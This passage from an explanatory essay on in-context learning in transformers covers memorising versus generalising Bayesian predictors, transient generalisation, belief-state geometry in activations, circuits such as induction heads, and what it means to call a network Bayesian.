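where σ² is the variance of the noise. If the prior is the whole Gaussian distribution, the ideal is ridge regression, as it was for the single slope. The first ideal has the lowest possible training loss, so training should push the transformer towards it.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first ideal and did poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression much faster than the first ideal's did. It became far better than that ideal at new tasks, but had a higher loss than the ideal on its training tasks.

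To test whether the transformer just needed more training to learn so many tasks, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of sequences per task. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, extra training moved the transformer away from ridge regression, as this explanation predicts. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra training moved it closer to ridge regression. By then the transformer had seen each task thousands of times. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change that threshold.

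They also tested whether the transformer might be remembering the training tasks imprecisely. They blurred the first ideal predictor by replacing each task in its prior with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor. Weight decay lowered the threshold, while making the small transformer deeper or wider raised it. The transformer therefore seems to generalise sooner when memorising is harder.

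### Two predictors for the urn game

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) give the two Bayesian ideals general names in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. The memorising predictor has a prior that covers only the tasks seen in training, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole distribution from which those tasks were drawn.

Suppose a factory makes urns in which every proportion of red balls is equally common. We train a transformer only on draws from two of them, one with 80% red balls and one with 30%, using each equally often. The memorising predictor's prior includes only these two urns. After eight reds in a row, the 80% urn is about 2,600 times as likely as the other, so the predictor gives red a probability of about 0.80. The generalising predictor's prior includes every urn the factory could make, so it follows Laplace's rule of succession and gives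 red a probability of (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.90.

| Draws so far | Memorising predictor's probability of red | Generalising predictor's probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 8 reds | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 8 blues | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 20 reds and 20 blues | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The last row shows how badly the memorising predictor can do outside its training set. Half the balls drawn so far are red, but neither training urn is half red, and the 30% urn fits the draws better than the 80% urn. The predictor therefore gives red a probability of 0.30, and more draws from a half-red urn will make it more certain that the balls come from the 30% urn.

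In games with the trained urns, the memorising predictor has the lower average loss, because a few draws are enough to identify the urn and therefore its exact proportion. This advantage shrinks as we train on more urns. With thousands of them, almost any proportion is close to that of some trained urn, so the two predictors usually give nearly the same answer.

### Three families of tasks

Wurgaft and colleagues compared small transformers with these predictors on three families of tasks. These include a version of the urn game with at least eight types of ball instead of two, and the regression problem that Raventós and colleagues used.

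The third task is classification. Each item is a list of random numbers with a label, 0 or 1. The transformer receives a sequence of noisy items with their labels, then another noisy version of one of those items without its label, and has to predict the missing label. The memorising predictor compares the last item with all the items in the training set and ignores the rest of the sequence. The generalising predictor looks for similar items earlier in the sequence and uses their labels, so it also works for items that never appeared in training.

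For each family, Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and recorded their predictions throughout training. They scored each set of predictions from 0 (matching the generalising predictor) to 1 (matching the memorising predictor). In the two-urn game, a transformer that gave red a probability of 0.85 after eight reds would score about 0.5.

The same pattern appeared in all three families. Transformers trained on few tasks memorised them almost at once. Those trained on many tasks generalised, and often kept doing so until training ended. With intermediate numbers of tasks, a transformer first behaved much like the generalising predictor, then shifted towards the memorising one and lost much of its ability to solve new tasks. Researchers call this transient generalisation.

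The memorising predictor has the lower training loss throughout, so training loss alone doesn't explain why the transformer generalises at all, or why it does so before it memorises.

### The tradeoff between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues answer with a rational analysis in Anderson's sense. They ask what an ideal learner would do if it were choosing between the two predictors, preferred simple solutions, and learned from data as inefficiently as neural networks do. Such a learner would average the predictors:

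output = P(M | training data) × M + P(G | training data) × G

where M and G are the predictions of the memorising and generalising predictors. If the memorising predictor has a probability of 0.25, the output after eight reds is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.90, or 0.875. Bayes' rule appears at two levels here. Each predictor averages over urns, and the learner averages over predictors.

The odds on the memorising predictor are the prior odds multiplied by how much better it explains the training data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and Wurgaft and colleagues arrive at

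η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

where η is the natural logarithm of the odds. If η is 0, the two predictors have equal weight. If it is 2, the memorising predictor has a weight of 0.88, and if it is −2, a weight of 0.12.

The first term measures the evidence from training. ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's, so it measures the advantage of memorising. N is the number of training steps. An ideal learner would gain the same amount of evidence from each step, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Neural networks learn less from each successive step, and their loss typically falls as a power of the amount of training, so N is raised to the power 1 − α. If α is 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence. The constant γ sets the scale.

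The second term measures the preference for simplicity. A predictor's complexity, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that implements it. The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to 2^(−K^β), so it falls as the program gets longer, and β controls how quickly. ΔK^β is log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), the difference between the two predictors' complexity penalties. The memorising predictor's program grows with the number of training tasks because it has to store every one, while the generalising predictor stores none, so its program stays the same length.

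Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and the complexity term is 20. After 10,000 steps, the evidence is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so η is −10 and the transformer's output is almost entirely the generalising prediction. After 40,000 steps, the evidence is 20 and the predictors have equal weight. After 90,000 steps, the evidence is 30, η is 10 and the transformer has memorised its tasks. The memorising predictor's weight rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between about 32,000 and 48,000 steps.

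Generalisation comes first because the simpler predictor has the higher prior, and early training provides little evidence against it. Generalisation disappears later because the memorising predictor fits the training data better, and enough evidence can outweigh any fixed preference for simplicity. With very few tasks, the memorising predictor is a short program, so the transformer memorises almost immediately.

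Adding tasks delays memorisation by making the memorising program longer and by bringing the two predictors' losses closer together. If the added tasks double the complexity term in our example and halve the difference in loss, the predictors have equal weight after 640,000 steps instead of 40,000. If training stopped at 500,000 steps, the transformer would then appear to have settled permanently on the generalising predictor.

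### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the two predictors' losses directly and estimated their complexities. They then chose the three remaining values, α, β and γ, to bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the transformer's. They fitted these values across 11 training runs at a time, each with a different number of tasks, and repeated this for 72 combinations of task family, network width, sequence length and task size. For each combination, they held back a fifth of the data points to check the fit.

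The formula matched the transformers' predictions closely without using their weights. The mean R², the share of variance explained, was 0.97 in regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn game. The formula has only three fitted numbers. An earlier method, which fits a separate mixture of predictors at every point in training for each number of tasks, would often need more than 900 here.

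Part of this success comes from the choice of predictors. If a transformer always behaves like M, like G or like something in between, some weighted average will fit it well at every point. It is harder for a formula with three parameters to predict how the weight changes with both the amount of training and the number of tasks. The formula's weights still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the transformers' positions on the scale from generalising to memorising. The fit worsened when Wurgaft and colleagues removed any of the three parameters. Without α, for instance, the formula predicted memorisation much too early.

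The formula also made new predictions. The transformer's position on the scale should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and it should change most sharply where the two predictors have equal weight. Both held in the urn game. The formula also predicted that the time before memorisation takes over should grow faster than the number of tasks. This was tested by training transformers for 2 million steps on 256 urns and 10 million steps on 512. The time grew faster than the number of urns, but in these two longest runs memorisation came even later than the formula predicted.

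Wider networks memorised more, and the best-fitting β was smaller for them, as if the penalty on complexity were weaker. This agrees with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found for larger versions of their small transformer. But β was fitted separately for each width, so the formula describes the effect of width without predicting it.

The account covers only settings where two predictors explain nearly all the behaviour, and it doesn't apply to the very start of training, before the transformer resembles either. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it only to sequences from the training tasks, so they haven't shown that it predicts what a transformer will do with new ones. When they kept the training step size constant, some transformers stopped partway to the memorising predictor, although the formula implies they should reach it. Gradually reducing the step size helped in some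 runs, but small changes to the training set-up could remove the benefit.

The weakest part of this explanation is probably its measure of complexity. No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program for a predictor, so Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor in Python, compressed the code and any stored data with four standard tools, and used the size of the smallest file. But an operation that is short in Python may be hard for a transformer to learn. In three of the classification settings, transformers trained on few items memorised them, which the file sizes did not predict. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the size of the generalising predictor's code by five in those settings. Copying a label from earlier in the sequence may well be harder for a transformer than the file size suggests, but they chose the correction after seeing the results.

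### Does generalisation last?

The formula conflicts with the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported. They concluded that, above a certain number of tasks, extra training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a transformer can approach ridge regression and the memorising predictor at the same time, and that their transformers were approaching the memorising predictor faster. They expect that further training would eventually lead to memorisation for every number of tasks they tried.

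This leaves the question open. The regression runs they single out used 256 and 512 tasks, far below the threshold of 2,048 to 4,096 that Raventós and colleagues estimated for their small transformer. The data in those runs also contained less noise, which makes the training tasks easier to tell apart.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) supports a permanent threshold, although it uses a different kind of task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, where the chance of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. A transformer can count either how often each symbol occurs or how often each symbol follows another. After ABABABAB, the first count makes A and B equally likely, while the second makes A almost certain. Each count can support memorising or generalising, so there are four Bayesian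 predictors rather than two. The transformers resembled different predictors at different stages of training.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below about 94 chains, the transformers memorised without acquiring the predictor that generalises better. Above 94, they acquired it abruptly, then memorised if trained for long enough. Above about 7,000 chains, Gibson and colleagues expect generalisation to last indefinitely, because the network can no longer store and retrieve that many chains. They extrapolated this second threshold from the time before memorisation took over, which grew so steeply with the number of chains that their fitted curve becomes infinite near 7,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the network had memorised, gave about 5,000.

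The lower threshold seems to depend on how quickly the network learns a generalising circuit relative to a memorising one. Slowing the learning of the generalising circuit without changing the architecture roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain raised the threshold tenfold. Near 94 chains, transformers with different starting weights trained on the same distribution of tasks, yet some generalised early and others never did.

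These results are hard to derive from the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues. Slowing one circuit doesn't change either predictor's loss or file size, so the formula could fit the shift only with new values for its fitted parameters. It also gives the two predictors the same weights for transformers that differ only in their starting points. And it makes memorisation inevitable unless the two predictors have the same loss, whereas a real network may lack the capacity to memorise. Still, both studies show the same broad pattern, with transient generalisation at intermediate numbers of tasks and a delay that grows steeply as tasks are added.

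Researchers also disagree about why generalisation is transient. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) contrasts accounts based on competing circuits with those based on a weighted average of the two solutions. It studies kernel regression, a simpler method that doesn't learn its own features, and finds that this method learns simple statistics of the tasks before complicated ones. If transformers do the same, that could be another reason they generalise before they memorise, because ridge regression, the generalising solution, needs only the average and spread of the tasks, while memorising requires the details of each one.

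### Is the generalising transformer "non-Bayesian"?

None of these transformers has Bayes' rule built in, so all of them are non-Bayesian networks. Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" differently in their title, to describe a transformer's predictions when they depart from the ideal for the training tasks.

A transformer trained on our two urns might give red a probability of 0.90 after eight reds. That is too high for a player who knows that only those two urns exist, since neither is more than 80% red, but exactly right for a player who thinks the urn could be any that the factory makes. So the prediction is Bayesian under the second player's prior but not the first's. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore think we should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, rather than whether it is.

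The researchers who generated the tasks fixed both priors before training began, so they did not invent the second one to fit the result. It is therefore informative that the transformers moved towards the full distribution behind the training tasks, although they were trained on only a sample of it.

Wurgaft and colleagues also describe the choice between predictors as approximately Bayesian, given slow learning and a preference for simplicity. This claim is less secure because it depends on fitted parameters and on using file size to measure complexity.

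The formula also departs from Bayesian updating when the two predictors have similar weights, because the weights are set in training and stay fixed during a game. A Bayesian who began a game undecided between the two priors would keep revising those weights as the balls appeared. After 40 reds in a row, she would be almost certain that the urn was not one of the two from training, and would give red a probability of about 0.98. With equal weights, the formula gives 0.89. Such a run is very rare in games with the trained urns, so sequences from the training tasks provide little evidence about whether a transformer would follow the formula or the Bayesian.

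## Can an ideal solution guide the search for mechanisms inside a network?

The Bayesian predictors in the last section match a transformer's outputs without showing how it computes them, but they can still help researchers find out. To derive the ideal prediction, we have to work out what information a predictor needs to keep from the data so far. We can then look for that information in a network's activations.

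### Keeping track of a hidden state

In the urn game, the urn stays the same throughout. Prediction is harder when the hidden cause keeps changing, as it does in a hidden Markov model. This kind of source is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it may move to another state, and then it emits a token. An observer sees only the tokens.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. State 1 then emits A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B and state 3 favours C with the same probabilities.

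An ideal observer who knows these numbers keeps a belief state, which is the probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of three probabilities, and the next token is x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT^(x) ÷ [the sum of the three entries of ηT^(x)]

where T^(x) is a matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i moves to state j and emits x. This is Bayes' rule with an extra step, because the observer has to allow for a move before weighing the new token.

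Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees an A. The belief state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Before the next token, the possibility of a move lowers the probability of state 1 to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725 and raises the other two to about 0.114 each. The next token is a B, which has a likelihood of 0.075 in state 1, 0.85 in state 2 and 0.075 in state 3. Multiplying the probabilities by these likelihoods gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085, and dividing each by their total gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). State 2 is now the most probable, but state 1 is still much more probable than state 3 because of the earlier A.

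### A fractal in the residual stream

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token has a fixed rule for moving the point. The rule for A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy nearer the corner for state 1, and the rules for B and C do the same for the other two corners. There are three possible points after one token, nine after two and 59,049 after ten. Each rule acts on the points that all three rules produce, so each copy contains smaller copies, and the possible belief states form a fractal.

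This gave Shai and colleagues a detailed picture to look for. Their transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers at each position. They recorded those numbers for every possible sequence that fits in its ten-token window, and calculated the ideal belief state for each. Then they used linear regression to find the matrix W and the constants c that make

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible, where a is the 64 activations and b is the belief state. A map of this kind can rotate, stretch and flatten the cloud of activations, but it can't bend it. When they plotted the results, the fractal appeared in fine detail, although the transformer had never received any information about the hidden states.

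The researchers ran controls because a regression on 64 numbers might seem likely to produce a triangle from almost any data. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

Mess3 still isn't a decisive test. Its belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a network that stored only its next prediction would pass. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the observer has to remember the first because it helps determine the third.

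This source has 36 possible belief states, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. The transformer represented these states differently even when their predictions matched. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, while differences in next-token predictions explained only 31%. The representation was spread across the layers, and the final layer alone didn't contain it, which makes sense because that layer only has to produce the next token.

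These experiments establish what the transformer represents, but Shai and colleagues say they did not look for a circuit that carries out the updates. Knowing the ideal solution also does not guarantee that a linear regression will recover the belief states from the network. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Researchers had to discover by experiment that training tends to produce the linear arrangement.

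Researchers also have to decide which hidden states to look for, because different hidden processes can produce identical data, as with the bent coin and the bag of tickets. Shai and colleagues expect a transformer to represent belief states for the smallest model that generates the data, since a good predictor needs to separate pasts that lead to different futures.

### Belief states in large language models

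These transformers were tiny, and each was trained on a single source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed. For each sequence, a language model had to infer the source as well as its current state. The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off.

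Linear regression on activations from the last 5,000 tokens recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Balcells and colleagues then edited the activations at the last ten positions, moving them from the actual belief state towards a different one. In the later layers, this edit shifted the model's predictions to roughly what the new belief state implies. Inserting an unrelated belief state did not produce those predictions, so merely disturbing the activations can't explain the result.

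The high R² values probably overstate how much the models track. For most sources, regressions also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each token depended on at most the previous token. Balcells and colleagues also selected sources that the models could predict well. A belief state contains the next-token prediction, so the edits may have worked mainly through that part.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer to ordinary language, using a model trained on readable text in which a hidden variable moved among eight states. Regression recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs. But a control model trained on the same eight states, without learning how each constrains the next, had an R² only about 0.08 lower. Much of a belief state can be recovered from a model that, for example, identifies the current topic without tracking how topics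 follow each other.

### Why attention produces a different fractal

A transformer can't easily compute belief states the way our observer did. The observer updates after every token, starting each time from its previous result, but an attention head handles all the earlier tokens at once. The head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, one from each position so far. In the first layer, each vector depends only on the token at its position and on the position itself.

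In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3. The activations after the MLP formed the fractal of belief states. The activations after attention but before the MLP formed a clearly different fractal.

To explain it, Piotrowski and colleagues asked what Bayesian updating would look like if it could only add up separate contributions from the tokens. Start with the belief state before any tokens, π, which is 1/3 for each hidden state. For each token, work out what an observer would believe about the current state after seeing that token alone, and subtract π. This gives the token's correction. Then add all the corrections to π:

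r = π + sum over positions s of [P(current state | token at s) − π]

Every term in brackets comes from Bayes' rule. The addition doesn't, because it treats each token as if the others weren't there.

In one version of Mess3, the source stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It emits the current state's favoured token with probability 0.6 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.2. If the current token is A, the belief state from that token alone is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the correction is +0.267 for state 1 and −0.133 for each of the others. If the A came one position earlier, the source may have moved since, so the belief state is (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) and the correction is 0.55 times as large. Each further position multiplies the correction by 0.55. In general the factor is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to a particular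 other state.

The table compares the ideal belief state with the sum of corrections for this source.

| Tokens so far | Ideal belief state | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| A, A | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| A, B | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| A long run of A's | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |

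The last row shows the problem with adding. Someone who already thinks the source is in state 1 expects another A and learns little from it, but the sum counts every A fully, apart from the discount for distance. With the numbers that Shai and colleagues used, two A's would give state 1 a value of 1.29, which is too large to be a probability. So the points after attention aren't belief states, and in some cases they don't even approximate them.

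When Piotrowski and colleagues plotted the sum for every sequence, they got the fractal they had found after attention. The match was close when the probability of the favoured token was between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsened outside that range.

The equation also predicts that the attention head's vectors for A, B and C should point towards the three corners of a triangle. Its attention should depend on how far back a token is, not on which token it is, and should fall by a factor of 0.55 per position. Both predictions were right. A subtler prediction, also correct, was that the first token in a sequence should have a shorter vector, to compensate for the unusually large share of attention it gets from the second position, which has only two tokens to attend to. The clearest failure was that the token embeddings at the first two positions pointed the opposite way from the prediction.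 Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain this.

The analysis also predicts how many heads the network needs. When x is 0.5, the source always leaves its current state, and the factor 1 − 3x is −0.5. An A one position back counts against state 1, because the source has probably just left it, while an A two positions back counts slightly in favour. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't push towards a corner for some distances and away from it for others. Two heads can, if one handles the even distances and the other the odd ones, with its vectors reversed. Transformers with one head did worse on these sources and represented the belief states incompletely. When they had a second head, the two heads split the even and odd distances as predicted, and the correct fractal appeared.

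The MLP then turns the sums into belief states. It works on each position separately, so it can't go back to the tokens and redo the update. It can only transform one fractal into the other, for instance by moving 0.926 back to 0.818. Piotrowski and colleagues show that it does this, but they have no equation for the transformation.

Explaining the first fractal required both Marr's computational level and the architecture. Bayes' rule alone predicts only the belief states, and a researcher who looked for those after attention would have concluded that the layer wasn't doing inference. Knowing only that attention adds vectors, a researcher couldn't have predicted any particular pattern. Together, Bayes' rule and the architecture predict a non-Bayesian step that looks strange until one knows what it approximates. The account covers only one-layer transformers and one family of sources, and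 its details no longer hold when the first layer has many heads. The evidence for it also comes mostly from comparing predicted activations with measured ones, rather than from editing activations.

### Four predictors and their circuits

With two layers, a transformer has more ways to combine tokens, and several different ideals may be relevant. Gibson and colleagues used their four Bayesian predictors, which count either symbols or transitions and either memorise or generalise, to identify stages of training. They then looked for the circuit behind each stage. Their transformers trained on K Markov chains over 10 symbols, in sequences of up to 256. The best generalising predictor gives a symbol the probability

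(m + 1) ÷ (n + 10)

where n is how many times the current symbol has occurred earlier in the sequence, and m is how many of those times the symbol in question came next. This is Laplace's rule of succession for ten outcomes instead of two.

The predictors show which mechanisms to look for. Only attention moves information between positions, so a transformer that counts transitions must have an attention layer that connects each symbol to the one before it. Gibson and colleagues found this attention pattern in the first layer when the network's outputs matched a transition-counting predictor, but not when they matched a symbol-counting one.

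They then traced the circuits by treating the transformer as a graph with 23 connections between its parts. They blocked one connection at a time, replacing the vector it carried with the average over many sequences, and measured how much the output changed. They kept the connections that mattered, blocked all the others at once to check that the remaining circuit could still perform the task, and added or removed a few connections where necessary.

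| Predictor | What it needs from the sequence | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalises from symbols | How often each symbol has occurred | The first attention layer averages over all positions, and the first MLP turns the average into a prediction. |
| Memorises, using symbols | The same frequencies, to identify the training chain | The first attention layer averages as before, and both MLPs combine the result with the current symbol to retrieve that chain's probabilities. |
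| Generalises from transitions | What has followed the current symbol | Induction head |
| Memorises, using transitions | Which symbols follow which, to identify the training chain | Encoder-pool-decoder |

An induction head is a two-step circuit that researchers first identified in large language models. Suppose the sequence so far is A B C A D A B A. The first attention layer adds to each position a record of the symbol before it, so the positions that hold B, D and B each have a record of A. At the final A, the second attention layer attends to the positions with that record and averages their symbols, which gives two-thirds B and one-third D.

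After so few examples, the ideal predictor spreads probability more evenly, giving 3/13 to B, 2/13 to D and 1/13 to each of the other eight symbols. The difference shrinks as examples accumulate. The trained circuit also differs from the usual description of an induction head, because its second attention layer compares outputs of the first MLP rather than the symbols themselves.

The encoder-pool-decoder circuit doesn't search for matches. The first attention layer and MLP encode each pair of neighbouring symbols as a vector. The second attention layer pools these vectors by averaging them over the whole sequence, which produces what Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. The second MLP decodes the task vector together with the current symbol to get the probabilities for the next one. In symbols,

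φ = average over positions i of λ(s_(i−1), s_i), and prediction = ψ(s_n, φ)

where s_i is the symbol at position i, s_n is the current symbol, λ is the encoder, φ is the task vector and ψ is the decoder.

The encoder must be nonlinear. If it added a vector for the first symbol in each pair to a vector for the second, the average would depend only on how often each symbol occurs. Long sequences of ABABABAB and AABBAABB would then have almost the same task vector, since both are half A and half B. The circuit therefore needs one MLP before the averaging and another after it. One-layer transformers have only one attention layer and one MLP, and they showed neither of the transition-counting stages.

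To test this account, Gibson and colleagues used activation patching to move the task vector from one chain's sequence into another's. The transformer then predicted the next symbol with the first chain's probabilities. Further tests with linear decoders suggested that the task vector represents which training chain is likely, rather than the transition frequencies. That is close to the posterior distribution in the corresponding Bayesian predictor. With 64 and 128 chains, the circuit needed many more connections to restore the transformer's performance, although inserting task vectors still worked.

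### Two ways to generalise

The circuits help explain the two thresholds in K, near 94 and near 7,000. Between these thresholds, memorising eventually replaces the induction head because recognising a known chain takes less data. With 128 chains, the memorising predictor nears its best performance after about 100 symbols, while the generalising one needs about 10,000 to perform comparably.

Near the second threshold, the difficulty seems to lie in the decoder, which has to store all the chains. Gibson and colleagues built a simpler network with only an encoder, an average and a decoder. Removing a hidden layer from the decoder cut tenfold the number of chains at which memorising stopped helping, while adding a layer to the encoder made hardly any difference. The threshold also rose roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector.

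The stripped-down network can't form an induction head, but its loss still approached that of the best generalising predictor when it trained on enough chains. This worked if the task vector had at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold a probability for every pair of the 10 symbols. The decoder could then read the transition frequencies from the task vector instead of recognising a stored chain. So two different circuits can in principle reach the same optimal generalisation, and a researcher who saw only the predictions couldn't tell which one a network was using.

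The ideal doesn't explain why the ordinary transformer builds an induction head either. Gibson and colleagues trace the head's formation to small regularities in the data that bias early training. For instance, in randomly drawn chains, the next symbol matches the one before the current symbol slightly more often than chance. Attending to the previous symbol therefore lowers the loss a little from the start, before the second layer has learned to use this information. When they removed this regularity from the data, the transformer took longer to start attending to the previous symbol.

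### Many algorithms for one regression

Researchers agree on the ideal solution for in-context linear regression but have proposed several algorithms for how a transformer reaches it. When tasks are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, as in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the ideal is ridge regression. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a transformer could calculate the ridge solution directly or approach it with gradient descent.

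Our earlier example, with data points (1, 3) and (2, 6) and a penalty of λ = 1, shows the difference. The closed-form method calculates the slope in one go, as 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5. Gradient descent starts from a slope of 0. A Newton-like method improves an estimate of 1/6 by repeatedly replacing its current estimate v with v(2 − 6v), then multiplies the result by 15. If gradient descent has a step size of 0.1 and the Newton-like method starts with v = 0.1, their successive estimates of the slope are:

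| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton-like method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Third | 2.34 | 2.436 |
| Fourth | 2.436 | 2.498 |

Gradient descent removes 60% of the remaining error at each step, while the Newton-like method squares the proportional error. If each layer of a transformer performed one step, we could try to tell the methods apart by reading an estimate from each layer and seeing how quickly the error shrinks.

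The case for gradient descent began with the structure of attention. The first step of gradient descent gives a slope of 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, so the prediction for a new input of 4 is 0.1 × [3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)] = 6. This prediction adds up the earlier targets, each weighted by the product of its input and the new one, and a simplified "linear" attention layer computes this kind of sum. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes an earlier construction in which one such layer performs one step of gradient descent. The construction shows that a transformer could use gradient descent, but it doesn't show that training leads to it.

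*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a linear-attention transformer learned mainly the closed-form calculation rather than gradient descent. A closed-form solution requires a division, but linear attention can only multiply and add. Both papers observe that gradient descent in effect divides by multiplying and adding repeatedly, and a transformer can approximate the closed form in the same way. This makes the two proposals harder to distinguish than their names suggest. The papers also classify what seems to be the same earlier proof differently, one as a closed-form solution for ridge regression and the other as a single Sherman–Morrison update, which revises a solution to include one more example.

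Outputs can help distinguish early-stopped gradient descent from ridge regression if the problem has more than one weight. With a single slope, the two methods can match exactly, as when two steps of gradient descent and ridge regression with λ = 5/3 both recovered 75% of the least-squares slope. But for a second, independent weight that the data measure a fifth as well, the same two steps would recover only 19% of the least-squares value, while ridge regression with the same penalty would recover 37.5%.

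## Does a close fit show that a network performs Bayesian inference?

A transformer can reach the ideal answer to a regression problem by several methods, so matching that answer doesn't show which one it uses. Researchers who call a network "Bayesian" may be making any of three claims, and each claim needs different evidence.

### Outputs, states and updates

The weakest claim is that the network's outputs match the ideal. In the urn game, for example, the network should give red a probability of 0.7 after two reds and 0.625 after two reds and then a blue. We can test this using only the network's predictions.

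A stronger claim is that the network's internal states encode the posterior. If they do, something in the activations after two reds should correspond to the 0.9 probability of urn A. Researchers test this by trying to recover the posterior from the activations, and by editing the activations to see whether the predictions change accordingly.

The strongest claim is that the network computes its predictions by updating the posterior. It would start from 0.9 for urn A, combine that number with the next ball, and base its prediction on the result. Finding the posterior in the activations isn't enough to establish this, because the network might recompute the posterior from all the balls each time, or it might make its predictions without using the posterior.

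A clerk who writes down every ball and looks up the whole sequence in a book of predictions gives ideal outputs. We could work out the posterior from her notes, but she never updates it. The other clerk keeps a tally of how many more reds than blues he has seen. Each red ball multiplies the odds on urn A by three, so with a fair coin his tally is the logarithm of those odds in base 3. When he adds 1 for a red ball, he is applying Bayes' rule on a logarithmic scale, although he has never heard of the urns. Whether a device updates a posterior therefore depends on how its states change with the data, not on whether anyone designed it to do so.

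### Can we always find a prior that fits?

Even matching outputs are weak evidence that a network performs Bayesian inference if we choose the ideal Bayesian solution after seeing those outputs. Suppose a network predicting coin flips always gives heads a probability of 0.5, even after 50 heads in a row. It seems to have learned nothing from the flips, but a Bayesian who started out certain that the coin was fair would make the same predictions.

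Another network predicts each toss from the previous one alone, giving heads a probability of 0.7 after heads and 0.3 after tails. If the data come from a coin with a fixed bias, no prior can justify these predictions. Heads-tails and tails-heads contain the same evidence about the bias, but the network gives heads a probability of 0.3 after the first sequence and 0.7 after the second. If the source is instead a Markov chain that repeats its last symbol 70% of the time, the same predictions are ideal.

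The coin's tosses are exchangeable, meaning that reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that if this holds for sequences of every length, the source is equivalent to one that picks a bias from some prior and then tosses a coin with that bias. Sequences from an unknown Markov chain satisfy a weaker condition, that two sequences are equally probable if they start with the same symbol and contain the same transitions equally often. For example, HHTHT and HTHHT are equally probable because both start with H and have one HH, two HT and one TH. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) also describes this condition.

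Any network that assigns probabilities to the next token is trivially Bayesian for some source and some prior. If the source is the network itself, generating text by sampling from its own predictions, then the network is the ideal predictor of that text, with a prior that puts all its probability on that source. Calling a network Bayesian is therefore informative only if we fix the kind of source, and preferably the prior too, before we look at the network's predictions.

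### The complete class theorem

People sometimes cite the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, as a reason to expect any good predictor to be Bayesian. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, every admissible method is Bayesian for some prior. A method is admissible if no other method does at least as well whichever hypothesis is true and better under at least one of them.

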